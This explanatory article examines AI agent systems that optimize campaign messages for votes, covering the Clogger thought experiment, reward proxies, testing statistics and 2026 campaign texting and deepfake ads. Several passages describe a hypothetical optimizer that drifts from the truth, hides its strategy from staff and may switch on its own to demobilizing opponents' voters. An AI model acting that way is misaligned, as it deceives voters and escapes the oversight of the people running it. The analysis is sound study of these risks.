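# AI agents that optimize election messages for votes: how they work, what they risk and what the evidence shows

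## What a vote-optimizing campaign system is

A vote-optimizing campaign system is a set of AI agents that write election messages, choose who receives them, measure the response and revise the next messages to raise a vote or turnout score. It does this with little or no human approval of each message. An AI agent is software built around an AI model that can act as well as produce words. For example, it can send a text, query a voter list or start a survey. Campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes, so such a system would have an existing channel to use.

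Fung and Lessig (2023), in *Here’s what it might look like if A.I. is deployed to sway elections*, asked readers to imagine Clogger, a political campaign in a black box whose only objective is that the candidate who buys its services wins. Archon Fung, a political scientist, and Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, both at Harvard, wrote the article shortly after a US Senate hearing at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he was concerned that people might use language models (programs such as ChatGPT that generate text) to manipulate voters one by one.

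Clogger would have three abilities that earlier campaign software lacked. It would write an unlimited number of texts, emails and social media posts, each tailored to one person. It would use reinforcement learning, in which the computer tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. And it would hold conversations that change over the months of a campaign, based on a voter's earlier answers and on what had worked with other voters.

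Fung and Lessig worried about three consequences. First, Clogger could send messages that have nothing to do with politics. If likely opponents of its candidate follow a sport, it might bury the other side's messages to them under sports news, or time off-putting advertisements to coincide with those messages. Second, Clogger's messages would not need to be true. A model that can state the facts accurately may still drift away from them if its score depends only on votes, so the argument does not require Fung and Lessig's stronger claim that the machine has no way of knowing what is true. Third, nobody would be able to find out what strategies the machine was using. A campaign could log every message, but the log would not show why the system had picked that message for that person. Fung and Lessig also expected that one side's machine would push the other side to get its own.

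### The optimization loop

Clogger is imaginary, but its procedure is easy to specify. It is an optimization loop of five steps, which the system repeats until the campaign ends.

1. The campaign chooses a reward, the number that the system has to increase. Ballots are secret, so this is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for votes such as a survey answer, a reply or a click.
2. A language model generates messages, often many versions of the same appeal.
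3. The system assigns messages to people. Microtargeting means choosing messages for small groups or individuals by using several pieces of personal data. Personalization goes further and writes the message for one person from what the campaign knows about that person.
4. The system measures what happened to the reward.
5. It updates, so that the next round contains more of what worked.

Suppose Ellen Marsh, a fictional candidate for governor, sets up such a loop and uses vote intention in a survey as the reward. The language model drafts twelve messages about public transport. One reads, "Your last bus home now leaves at eight. Ellen Marsh will bring back the late service." A second model, called a reward model, has learned from earlier responses to predict how much a message will shift people's vote intention. It gives this draft the highest score, and the system discards the other eleven.

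Researchers have built this selection step. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations in which an AI had tried to persuade people on political issues. In later conversations, the AI wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the person saw only the one that the reward model rated most persuasive. The study reproduced only part of the loop in an experimental setting, because the participants were British adults taking surveys and the researchers themselves applied the lessons from each round to the next.

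Marsh's system now runs a randomized experiment. It picks 400,000 voters in towns that have lost their late buses, then sends the text to a random half and nothing to the rest. Because the split is random, the two groups are alike on average in age, party, temperament and everything else, so any later difference between them must come from the text or from chance. If the system had texted bus riders and compared them with drivers, it would have counted any existing difference between those groups as an effect of the text.

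Three days later, 10,000 people in each half answer a survey. Among those who got no text, 5,000 plan to vote for Marsh, or 50%. Among those who got it, 5,200 do, or 52%. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups, which is two percentage points. (A percentage point is the unit of difference between two percentages. Going from 50% to 52% is a rise of two points, which is a 4% increase in Marsh's support.) The political scientists David Nickerson and Todd Rogers, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist (2014), put an average effect that large at the high end of what expensive campaigns achieve. The number of answers also matters, because with only 1,000 in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of two points or more, in either direction, over a third of the time.

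Many experiments measure opinion instead of vote intention, so a point means something different in their results. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, then subtracted a control group's average from the average of those who had talked to the AI. If talking to the AI moves everyone from 20 to 30, the effect is ten points, even though they all still disagree with the statement.

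The last step in Marsh's cycle is the update. Suppose the survey shows a gap of five points among people under 40 and none among older people. The system adds these results to the reward model's data, writes new versions of the bus text for younger voters and tries another subject on older ones. If it also adjusts the language model to make texts like the successful one more likely, it is doing reinforcement learning. Fung and Lessig point out that this method produced machines that beat any human at chess and Go. Those machines could play as many practice games as they needed, but a campaign faces its electorate only once. The system can get more practice on simulated voters, which are language models told to answer as voters of a given description, though their answers may not resemble those of real people.

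Much of this is older than AI agents. Nickerson, who directed experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign, and Rogers describe the method in *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (2014). A campaign sends a message to a random group, polls that group and a control group, and works out which types of people responded. Its analysts then give every citizen on the list a responsiveness score, send the message to those with high scores and avoid those it would probably annoy. But people wrote the messages, read the results and decided each next step.

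Agents could speed up message testing. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, projected that reinforcement-learning agents could run thousands of experiments an hour and infer voting intentions from the replies. This forecast can hold only for rewards that arrive within minutes, such as clicks and replies. Nickerson and Rogers note that most turnout experiments yield results only after Election Day.

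### Vote share, victory and turnout

Fung and Lessig first describe Clogger's goal as maximizing the chance of winning, and later as maximizing the share of the vote. Clogger would act differently depending on which goal it was given.

Let *pᵢ* be the probability that voter *i* chooses the candidate, in an election with *n* voters. The expected vote share is the average of all the *pᵢ*. A message that raises one person's probability by a tenth therefore adds the same amount whoever that person is. The probability of winning works differently. There each person's change counts in proportion to *δᵢ*, the chance that this person's vote decides the result:

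change in expected vote share = (1/*n*) × Σ (change in *pᵢ*)

change in probability of winning ≈ Σ *δᵢ* × (change in *pᵢ*)

*Generic Difference of Expected Vote Share and Probability of Victory Maximization* (Patty, 2004) proves that a platform that meets the mathematical conditions for the largest expected vote share almost never meets those for the best chance of winning. The model concerns policy positions, but the same arithmetic applies to anything that shifts the *pᵢ*. *Plurality and Probability of Victory* (2000) shows, however, that the two goals call for the same strategy when there are two candidates, nobody can abstain and all voters look identical to the campaign. Targeting systems don't meet the last condition, because they assume that voters differ.

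Patty proved that the strategies differ, but not by how much. In a single large constituency the gap may be slight, because everyone's chance of casting the deciding vote is nearly equal. In a US presidential election it is large. The Federal Election Commission (2017), in *Official 2016 Presidential General Election Results*, recorded 65.9 million votes for Hillary Clinton (48.2%) and 63.0 million for Donald Trump (46.1%), but Trump won by 304 electoral votes to 227. Clinton won California by about 4.3 million votes. Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by fewer than 78,000 votes combined, and those three states would have given Clinton a majority of electoral votes. A system rewarded for national vote share would have gained as much from a new supporter in Los Angeles as from one in Detroit, while a system rewarded for the probability of winning would have spent almost nothing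 in Los Angeles.

A system can use turnout as its reward without a survey, because official voter files in the United States record who voted, though not for whom. But turnout alone is a poor goal. Nickerson and Rogers observe that raising it is counterproductive when the people a campaign mobilizes support the opponent, so the system has to weight each person by likely support. In a two-candidate race, bringing someone with a 90% chance of supporting Marsh to the polls adds 0.8 votes to her expected lead (0.9 for her, minus 0.1 for her opponent), while bringing someone with a 30% chance reduces it by 0.4.

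By the same calculation, keeping home a voter who had a 10% chance of supporting Marsh also adds 0.8 votes to her lead. Lowering turnout among people who would probably support the opponent is called demobilization. If the reward counts only the lead, demobilization earns the same credit as getting supporters to vote, and the system will use whichever is cheaper unless the campaign forbids one of them.

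### How much a campaign can delegate

Campaigns can delegate different amounts of this work to AI. In the most cautious arrangement, AI drafts messages and staff approve each one before it goes out. This is not possible in two-way conversations, because staff cannot approve replies to questions that voters have not yet asked. Instead, staff approve the candidate's positions, the facts the AI may use and the subjects it must avoid, and the AI converses within those limits. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes such a tool to survey respondents as a campaign chatbot that adapts its arguments to what a person says about their views and concerns. A system is vote-optimizing in the full sense only when AI also sets the strategy, deciding whom to contact, about what and when, and learns from the results.

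Human approval is not a reliable way to tell a writing aid from an agent that runs a campaign's messaging, because a person may sign off on every message in both cases. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, or observer with an off-switch. A press officer who plans the week's messages and asks a model for wording is an operator. One who clicks "yes" on messages that an agent has planned, written and addressed is an approver, near the top of the scale. Feng and colleagues warn of rubber-stamping at that level, and a high volume of messages makes it likely. Twelve versions a day for each of fifty groups come to 600 messages, which would take one person more than three hours to read at twenty seconds each. Even a careful reader would judge each message separately and miss the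 pattern in who receives which.

Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A campaign could let a mediocre model contact everyone on its voter list unsupervised, while giving a very capable one no freedom to act on its own.

Autonomy is separate from optimization too. The Obama campaign's experiments optimized messages with people making the decisions, and a chatbot that recites an approved leaflet acts alone without optimizing anything. The risks that Fung and Lessig describe come from combining the two. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction for covert influence operations, between agents that alter messages and targets in response to feedback and agents that also revise their own intermediate objectives. It treats the second capability as speculative.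 In Marsh's campaign, the first kind of agent might find a better bus text, while the second might switch from persuasion to discouraging her opponent's supporters from voting if that improved its metrics.

The thought experiment assumes that a campaign can measure small effects well enough for a machine to learn from them, that messages written by AI change minds, that more information about a person makes those messages more persuasive, and that a changed survey answer becomes a vote. These are open questions, as are how truthful the messages remain after this kind of training, what happens when both sides use such a system, and which parts of the loop election law can regulate. The evidence comes from real campaigns, experiments on people and simulations. An experiment can isolate the effect of one conversation without showing that voters would ever agree to have it. Simulations can model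 a whole election, but no real voters take part in them.

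## What campaigns had handed to AI by the end of 2026

By the US midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns were using AI to make video ads, write hundreds of versions of an online ad and hold text conversations with voters. In the cases that have become public, people still set the goal, and they usually chose the audience and decided what to change next. AI did not run the whole optimization loop in any of these cases.

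Campaigns may have handed AI other tasks that outsiders don't know about. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (July 2026), companies that sell AI texting said their clients did not want publicity. Marty Santalucia, a partner at one of these companies, Vector Political, said candidates want to keep their "secret sauce" to themselves and that it is unclear how the public will react to the tool. Campaigns were even warier in 2024. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024) drew on interviews with 23 technology companies and seven campaigns, and found only a handful of candidates using AI. Three of the companies said campaigns would buy only if the public never found out.

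### Advertisements

The most visible change was in video, which Deseret News (2026) followed through the Texas race for the US Senate. In January, Ken Paxton, who was challenging Senator John Cornyn for the Republican nomination, paid for a 40-second clip of Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic candidate. The dance never happened, and small print disclosed that AI had made the clip. In March, Cornyn replied with an entirely AI-generated video attacking Paxton. It carried no disclosure, and neither did an AI ad that the Republican committee for Senate races had released days earlier, which showed James Talarico, another Democratic candidate, reading out his own old social media posts. By June, such ads were widespread, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026).

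Here AI did the second step of the loop, generating the message. Nothing in these reports suggests that it also picked the line of attack or tailored the video to each viewer. The same is true of well-known cases outside the United States. NPR (2024) reported that before Indonesia's 2024 election, the Golkar party used AI to make a video of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. The party's deputy chairman posted the video himself. In India that year, a trader in Jaipur told NPR that friends had forwarded him AI-generated memes.

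Other tools produce large numbers of ads. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) describes Push Digital Group, a Republican firm that uses AI to create hundreds of variants of its clients' ads and to help with strategy, targeting and data analysis. On the progressive side, BattlegroundAI and Chorus AI generate social media ads, and Quiller is building a system to speed up the writing of fundraising emails and texts. When Digiday covered BattlegroundAI in 2024, users could send colleagues an editable mock-up of an ad with a link for approving it. The company's co-founder, Maya Hutchinson, said clients used Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, more than any other platform to test ads and reach voters.

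Advertising platforms also automate decisions about which ads to show and to whom. An advertiser can upload several versions of an ad and choose a goal such as clicks, and the platform's software then shifts the budget toward the versions and viewers that produce them. A campaign that uploads AI-written versions has automated most of the cycle of writing and testing ads, using clicks as a proxy for votes. Staff still decide which versions to upload and when to write new ones. Optimizing for clicks may also favor the wrong viewers, because people who already plan to vote for the candidate may click more readily than those whose minds the ad could change.

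Firms also sell message testing as a separate service. Grow Progress' case study *From Risk to Winning Strategy* describes a progressive group that used the company's rapid message tests throughout an earlier Wisconsin Supreme Court election. The group's staff made the "big calls" based on the results. The company credits the testing with helping the group win by a large margin, but the victory doesn't show how the ads the group rejected would have done. Tests on simulated voters would be faster and cheaper than tests on people, but campaigns could rely on them only if the simulations were accurate enough.

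The first accounts published after the midterms were sceptical about AI advertising. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR that Talarico won the Texas Senate seat although he was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. Republican strategists, whose party had just suffered heavy losses, told her that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads. Talarico's win does not by itself show that the ads against him had no effect, since he might have won by more without them, and only a randomized experiment could determine whether they did.

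The data collected from AI ads may matter more than the ads themselves. According to Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, the data that AI companies gathered in 2026 will help them aim future ads at "hyper-specific audiences". That would extend automation from writing the ad to choosing who sees it. It is unclear whether this would win votes. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, a report on a meeting of researchers and policy experts at Georgetown University, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote two weeks after the midterms that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness in elections were still open.

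### The Wisconsin Supreme Court race

In the April 2026 election for a Wisconsin Supreme Court seat, a Democratic-aligned political action committee (a group that raises and spends money on elections) used AI to talk with voters by text. The committee, Defend Our Courts, hired a startup called Convos to text voters in support of Chris Taylor, a liberal judge and former Democratic legislator who was running against the conservative Maria Lazar. Taylor's campaign did not run the texting assistant, and its spokesperson said it could not control what outside groups did.

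Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes how Defend Our Courts aimed the assistant at people across the state who had been identified as undecided, but does not explain how they were identified. One opening text asked, "Got any questions about (Chris Taylor's) record and why it matters?" The sender introduced itself as a virtual assistant and invited the voter to reply at any time before the election. If the voter replied, the AI wrote the answers. Joe Bachman, a co-founder of the group, said he turned to Convos after seeing that most residents were still unsure whom to support less than two months before the vote. He said the purpose was to educate them.

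Tom Carroll, a co-founder of Convos, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the product differs from chatbots such as ChatGPT because it relies only on data from Defend Our Courts. According to Deseret News, this data covered Taylor's voting history, her policy positions and details of the election that voters had asked about. Limiting an assistant's sources reduces the risk of invented facts. But software that can answer any question in new wording still needs a language model to write the reply, and the model can misstate a document it has been given.

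Defend Our Courts said that more than 1.1 million people received texts and more than 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%. Deseret News gives matching figures of more than 1 million voters and more than 10,000 conversations, which took place in less than three weeks. The numbers come from the group that paid for the texts and the company that sent them. Neither report gives the cost or mentions a control group, so there is no measurement of whether the texts persuaded voters.

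The election result cannot fill that gap. PBS Wisconsin reported that Taylor won by 20 points, or 200,000 votes for every million cast. If all 10,000 people who replied had switched from Lazar to Taylor, the lead would have changed by 20,000 votes, so the assistant's conversations did not decide the race.

Even a control group might not have detected the effect of those conversations. Suppose that talking to the assistant raised support for Taylor by ten percentage points, a very large effect. Because only 0.9% of people replied, the average effect on everyone who got a text would be 0.09 points. Even if Defend Our Courts had texted a random half of its list and had been able to learn how all 1.1 million people voted, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between the two halves, in either direction, about a third of the time. The text might also influence people who read it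 and never answer, for instance by reminding them of the election, and the number of replies doesn't measure that effect.

People therefore still ran most of the loop in Wisconsin. Defend Our Courts chose the goal, supplied the facts and decided what kind of voter to contact. AI wrote the replies without a person approving each one. Convos says it tells its clients which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often, so the group could have learned from the conversations while they were going on. The inclusion of details voters had asked about suggests it did. But no report describes the software testing one argument against another or changing its approach to win more support.

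### AI texting in the midterms

Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, its first year. By July 2026 it had reached roughly half of its target of more than 100 for the year, Carroll told NPR. He called the assistant "the greatest volunteer you've ever had" and said it answers within 30 seconds in any language. The experts NPR consulted said Republicans were adopting such tools faster than Democrats, though nobody could say how many campaigns used them.

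Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the US House in heavily Republican West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centers that lack their neighbours' support. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, he said that using them was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, and justified it as another way to make people feel listened to. The article describes the texting agents used by campaigns like his as language models loaded with campaign-approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. They can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what each voter cares about, and some also try to change the voter's mind.

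Accounts differ on who starts the conversation. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who trains campaigns to use AI, told NPR that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and that the AI takes over when someone answers. Andrew Missey, Convos's other co-founder, described a more automated arrangement in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. The campaign uploads the candidate's biography, policies and events, and the agent sends the "starter texts" itself. Missey said that Convos encourages clients to disclose the AI in that first text, and that the software stops writing to people who ask it to stop. He also said that some people talk longer when they know they are texting an AI, but he called this evidence anecdotal.

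All the published response rates come from vendors, and they measure different things. Vector Political said in July that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. The NPR article that reported this also says that 5–10% of people respond, and that 10–20% of those go on to exchange ten or more texts. Both sets of figures can be true if Vector sends several texts to each person, or if it counts only longer exchanges as conversations. By the second set, 0.5–2% of people exchange ten or more texts with the bot.

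The texting company Subtext built IONCandidate with the AI company Akillion. Subtext claims a peak response rate of 4.77% for the product and calls this nearly five times the industry standard. That implies a standard of about 1%, close to the rate in Wisconsin. A peak is the best of several results, so a new client should expect a lower rate.

Vendors also gave CMOtech, a trade news site, figures for one campaign focused on Washington. It sent nearly 71,000 texts, of which 2% got a response. Nearly 14% of the people who "engaged" became donors, and they made 115 contributions, about one for every 600 texts sent. These figures are consistent only if engaging means more than responding, because a 2% response is about 1,400 people, but 115 donors are 14% of about 820.

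The harshest criticism in the NPR article comes from firms that sell older kinds of texting, which gives them a commercial reason to object. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, said using generative AI to communicate with voters is unethical, and that a disclaimer makes it better but defeats the purpose. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressives, warned that chatbots can give false information and that users can lead them into saying "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice. Campaigns can reduce the damage from an offensive reply by having the chatbot speak as an assistant, as in Wisconsin, instead of posing as the candidate.

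Jessica Alter, who chairs Tech for Campaigns, a digital marketing group for Democrats, was more skeptical of texting than of the AI. She said that political texting had worked until campaigns overused it, and that AI should not be used to rescue channels people already hate. A voter in Cleveland told NPR that she got up to five political texts a day and could not tell who was behind them. This limits what such a system could achieve, because even a better chatbot cannot persuade someone who deletes its first message.

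### From voters' replies to the next message

The conversations give campaigns a new source of data. NPR reported that the bots learn what each voter wants from a representative, and that campaigns use this information to shape later messages. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Civox Ashley* quotes a similar promise from the vendor of an earlier AI phone caller, which said its conversations produce data to "sharpen your targeting and outreach". But calls produce little data when voters give short answers. When Shamaine Daniels, a congressional candidate in Pennsylvania, used Ashley, some people talked at length but many gave one-word answers, her spokesperson told iNFOnews.

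As its makers describe it, IONCandidate comes closest to a closed loop. The campaign supplies its platform, voting record and approved messages, and the software uses them to answer voters in the candidate's voice. Subtext says it does this without "manual oversight", although it passes sensitive or complex conversations to staff. It then adds every exchange to that voter's file and uses the conversations to sort voters into audiences, which helps to choose who gets the next message.

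That description lacks two parts of a vote-optimizing system, a reward tied to votes and a randomized experiment to measure each message's effect. IONCandidate's makers advertise a response rate, but a voter may reply out of anger or boredom. A campaign could add both parts with existing methods, since the Obama campaign ran randomized experiments on its messages in 2012.

Learning from replies can also mislead a campaign when so few people reply. Suppose Ellen Marsh's campaign texts a million voters, 10,000 answer, and 4,000 of them ask about late buses. Her system would rank buses as the most promising subject. But the other 990,000 may care more about rent, and people who enjoy questioning a chatbot may differ from them in other ways too. Each round of messages about buses would then draw more replies from bus riders and seem to confirm the mistake.

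Fundraising is the part of a campaign where a fully automatic loop of testing and sending messages is easiest to build. A donation arrives within minutes, the campaign knows who gave it, and money is the actual goal rather than a proxy for it. A system can therefore compare two appeals on the same day and send the better one to everyone else. However, it would learn how to raise money from supporters, which is a different skill from winning votes among the undecided.

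### The AI developers' rules

Companies that develop AI models set their own limits on political use. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibited political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and demobilization. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, relaxed its rules in September 2025 to allow political writing, but still prohibited deceiving voters, disrupting elections, and voter and campaign targeting. Marsh's staff therefore could not use OpenAI's model for her bus text at all. They could use Claude to draft the text, but not to work out which voters to send it to. Both companies revise these policies periodically, so a campaign has to check the current version.

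A political consultant told Deseret News that consultants already use AI widely to draft speeches, write social media posts and research opponents. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse certain requests, scan what customers send and close accounts that break the rules. Enforcement is difficult because single requests often look harmless. For example, a paragraph about late buses could be for a candidate, a newspaper or a school essay. In experiments, commercial models have also argued for candidates when researchers told them to.

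Texting companies make it even harder for outsiders to check, because a campaign deals with the texting company, which may rent its model from a developer. Neither Wisconsin Public Radio nor Deseret News names the model behind the Wisconsin assistant, so readers cannot tell which developer's rules, if any, applied to it.

Anyone with suitable computers can run a freely downloadable model privately, so its developer never sees the requests and has no account to close. The licence may still forbid certain uses, but the developer would have to learn of a violation before it could enforce the licence. A campaign or vendor can also retrain a downloaded model however it likes, including by reinforcement learning on its own record of which messages worked. It can retrain a rented model only as far as the developer permits.

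A campaign that downloads a model still depends on other companies to deliver its messages. Apple has introduced features that can move unsolicited texts out of a user's main inbox, and Campaigns & Elections reports that these make it harder for campaigns to get their texts read, whichever model wrote them.

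## How the system would measure success

An optimization loop can improve only what it can measure, and a campaign cannot measure votes in time to adjust its messages. Because the ballot is secret, the campaign sees only the totals for each area, after the polls close. By then Ellen Marsh's system may have sent hundreds of different messages, and a result of 51% would not show which ones helped or hurt her.

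Researchers can get around ballot secrecy by randomizing places instead of people. They run ads in some areas and not in others, then compare the official results. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured the effect of social media ads on vote share and found it small. But the findings come after the election, so a system could use them only in a later race, with different candidates and issues.

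Small effects are a problem in themselves, because they take a great many people to detect. Suppose about half of voters support Marsh, and one of her two messages would raise her support by one percentage point more than the other. Her staff want an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which statisticians call 80% power. They also accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when the messages are equally good (5% significance). The number of answers they need is:

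people per message = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. *p* is the level of support and *d* is the difference to detect. With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.01, Marsh needs about 39,200 people per message, or 78,400 in all. Detecting a half-point difference would take four times as many people, because the formula squares *d*.

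Marsh would have to text 3.9 million people per message if 1% of them answered the survey, which is about the rate at which voters replied to the Wisconsin assistant. She can reduce the number by asking respondents about their party and past votes before they see the message. If those answers explain three-quarters of the variation in vote intention, she needs a quarter as many respondents, or 9,800 per message.

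### What a system would learn from each proxy

A system that has to learn during the campaign therefore needs a proxy, and its choice of proxy determines what it learns.

| Proxy | Speed | Noise | Distance from a vote | What a system would learn to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Minutes | Low, because ads reach many people | Far: existing supporters click too | Write eye-catching ads and show them to people who already agree |
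| Replies | Minutes to hours | Moderate: about one person in 100 replies | Far: angry people reply too | Ask provocative questions and text talkative people |
| Polls | Days | High: about three points either way with 1,000 people | Near, but with no link to any one message | Repeat whatever it was doing when support rose |
| Randomized survey tests | Hours to days | High when messages differ little | Near: what people say they will do | Prefer messages with a strong immediate effect, even if it fades |
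| Turnout records | Mostly after the election | Low in the records, though effects are small | A real act, but for an unknown candidate | Mobilize whoever is easiest to bring to the polls |

Digital strategists at Harmony Labs tested whether popular ads are also persuasive. They promoted 18 progressive video ads on Facebook and recorded clicks, likes, shares and time spent, according to Swayable's *Putting Metrics to the Test*. Swayable, which tests ads for campaigns, then measured each video's persuasiveness in randomized experiments. The viral ads were not necessarily persuasive, and in some cases more views were associated with less persuasion, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Are Your Digital Ads Persuading?*. Eighteen ads are too few to establish a general rule, and Swayable has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells persuasion testing as an alternative to counting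 clicks.

Clicks are a sensible reward for some ads. Barrett and McGregor (2025) point out in *No Better Than Soup?* that campaigns also use Facebook ads to build email lists, and a click on a sign-up form is close to that goal. The same reward causes problems when a campaign uses it for ads meant to change minds.

Pollsters ask people directly how they will vote, but polls cannot show why support changed. Suppose Marsh's system switches to messages about buses in the same week that a newspaper reports her opponent has not paid his taxes, and her support rises from 48% to 51%. A system rewarded for poll gains would then send more messages about buses, even if the rise was due to the tax story or to chance.

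Turnout records contain few errors, and many US states release lists of early voters before Election Day, so a system could learn a little in the final weeks about which messages raise turnout. It could not learn about persuasion from these records, because they don't show whom people voted for.

That leaves randomized survey tests as the best reward available during a campaign. Their known weakness is that people usually answer within minutes of seeing the message. If one ad moves people by two points for a day and another moves them by one point for a month, the test will favor the first.

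### What campaigns learned from 617 ads

The best evidence on these tests comes from campaigns. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 146 experiments that Swayable ran for 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns in the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The experiments covered 617 video ads and more than 500,000 respondents. Each respondent saw either a campaign ad or an unrelated public service announcement, for example about smoking, and then answered questions such as how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers had every experiment that met their criteria, so campaigns could not leave out ads that had no effect.

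The average ad raised support by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, by 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidential level and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. These are points on a rating scale that the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 100, but the results were similar when the researchers converted the ratings into votes.

The ads also differed in how persuasive they were. After separating real differences from chance, Hewitt and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation of the true effects was 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3 points in the three groups of races. The standard deviation measures how widely numbers spread around their average, and in a bell-shaped distribution about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average. So most ads in the 2020 races below the presidency had a true effect between 0.7 and 1.7 points. These differences are tiny in absolute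 terms, but an ad can easily be 50% more persuasive than the average one.

Campaigns could not have used the usual theories to pick those ads in advance. Research assistants rated each ad on features that academics and consultants consider important, such as whether it was negative, stirred anger, gave new facts about the candidate or featured an ordinary citizen. Hewitt and colleagues then checked whether ads with each feature had larger effects. The answer was consistent across elections in only one of 39 comparisons: in 2020, "pushier" ads made people like the candidate more, though they did not reliably win more votes. Features that predicted success in 2018 often did not in 2020. A system that starts with lessons from the last election may therefore have little advantage over one that starts from nothing.

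### Why the winning message disappoints

Testing can find better messages, but it also exaggerates how good they are. Suppose Marsh's system tests 20 messages on 2,500 people each, and the messages' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as in the 2020 races below the presidency. Each estimate then has a standard error of one point, meaning chance typically moves it about a point up or down.

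The test exaggerates the winning message's advantage, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. The results reflect both real differences between messages, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Their combined standard deviation is √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.12 points. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the apparent winner looks 1.87 × 1.12 ≈ 2.1 points better than the average message. But real differences account for only 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²), or one-fifth, of the variance in the results, so the winner's true advantage is about 0.4 points.

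Four times as many respondents would raise the winner's true advantage to about 0.7 points. Writing more messages without adding respondents would reduce it. If an AI wrote 200 messages and the system divided the same 50,000 people among them, only 250 people would see each message. The apparent winner would look almost nine points better than average but would really be about 0.2 points better, half the gain from testing 20 messages. A well-built system can correct for the exaggeration by shrinking every estimate toward the average, but the corrected estimates would only show how little the test had revealed.

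The cost of testing limits what AI can add. Hewitt and colleagues put the cost of making one video ad at $15,000 and the cost of testing at $2.50 per respondent. AI can produce a text message for almost nothing, but people still have to answer the surveys. Detecting a one-point difference between two messages takes 78,400 respondents, who would cost $196,000 at that rate.

Testing can still be a good investment. In the researchers' simulations of a typical US Senate race, a campaign that did not test its ads gained one vote for every $200 spent airing them. With $1 million, a campaign would win 5,000 votes without testing and 1,581 more with it. With $5 million, it would win 25,000 votes without testing and 15,197 more with it. The benefit grows nearly tenfold when the budget grows fivefold because a better ad is worth more when more people see it and a rich campaign can afford larger tests.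 The best strategy was to spend 10–13% of the media budget on testing. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, though the academics on the team analyzed the data independently.

The vote totals depend on the assumption that ads which differ by half in a survey also differ by half in the field, even though all the effects are much smaller there. Hewitt and colleagues say that, as far as they knew, nobody had tested this. Experts have also had to guess how much the effects shrink in the field. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what percentage of a 16-point survey effect would remain a day after people saw the same video as a YouTube ad. A system that used survey tests as its reward would need that percentage to decide whether a message was worth sending.

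### Adaptive testing

In the examples so far, every message gets the same number of respondents. Adaptive testing instead runs the experiment in waves and assigns more respondents in later waves to the messages that are doing well. These methods are called bandit algorithms, after a gambler who has to choose among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") without knowing which pays best.

*Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance* (2020) describes a common rule called Thompson sampling. After each wave, the system calculates the probability that each message is the best one, then divides the next wave in the same proportions. If a message about buses has a 60% chance of being best, one about rent 30% and one about schools 10%, the system shows them to 600, 300 and 100 of the next 1,000 respondents. It keeps testing the message about schools in case its poor early results were due to chance.

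*Adaptive Experimental Design* (Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green, 2021) cites a growing literature suggesting that adaptive designs are better than fixed ones at finding the best option. *Adaptive experiments for policy research* (Kasy and Sautmann) likewise argues that they find it faster and with fewer observations. They need fewer because they assign fewer respondents to messages that are unlikely to be the best.

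How much Marsh would save depends on how much her messages differ in effect. Suppose she again has 20 messages and 50,000 respondents. In the first wave, 1,250 people see each message, and the system keeps the five that score best. The other 25,000 people see only those five, so each of the five ends up with 6,250 respondents instead of 2,500. This cuts its standard error from 1 point to 0.63 without surveying more people. But if the true effects have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, about eight-ninths of the variation in the first wave is chance, and the most effective message has only about an even chance of reaching the second. If the messages differed as much as the 2018 ads did, more than half of the variation would be real, and the first wave would remove weak messages much more reliably.

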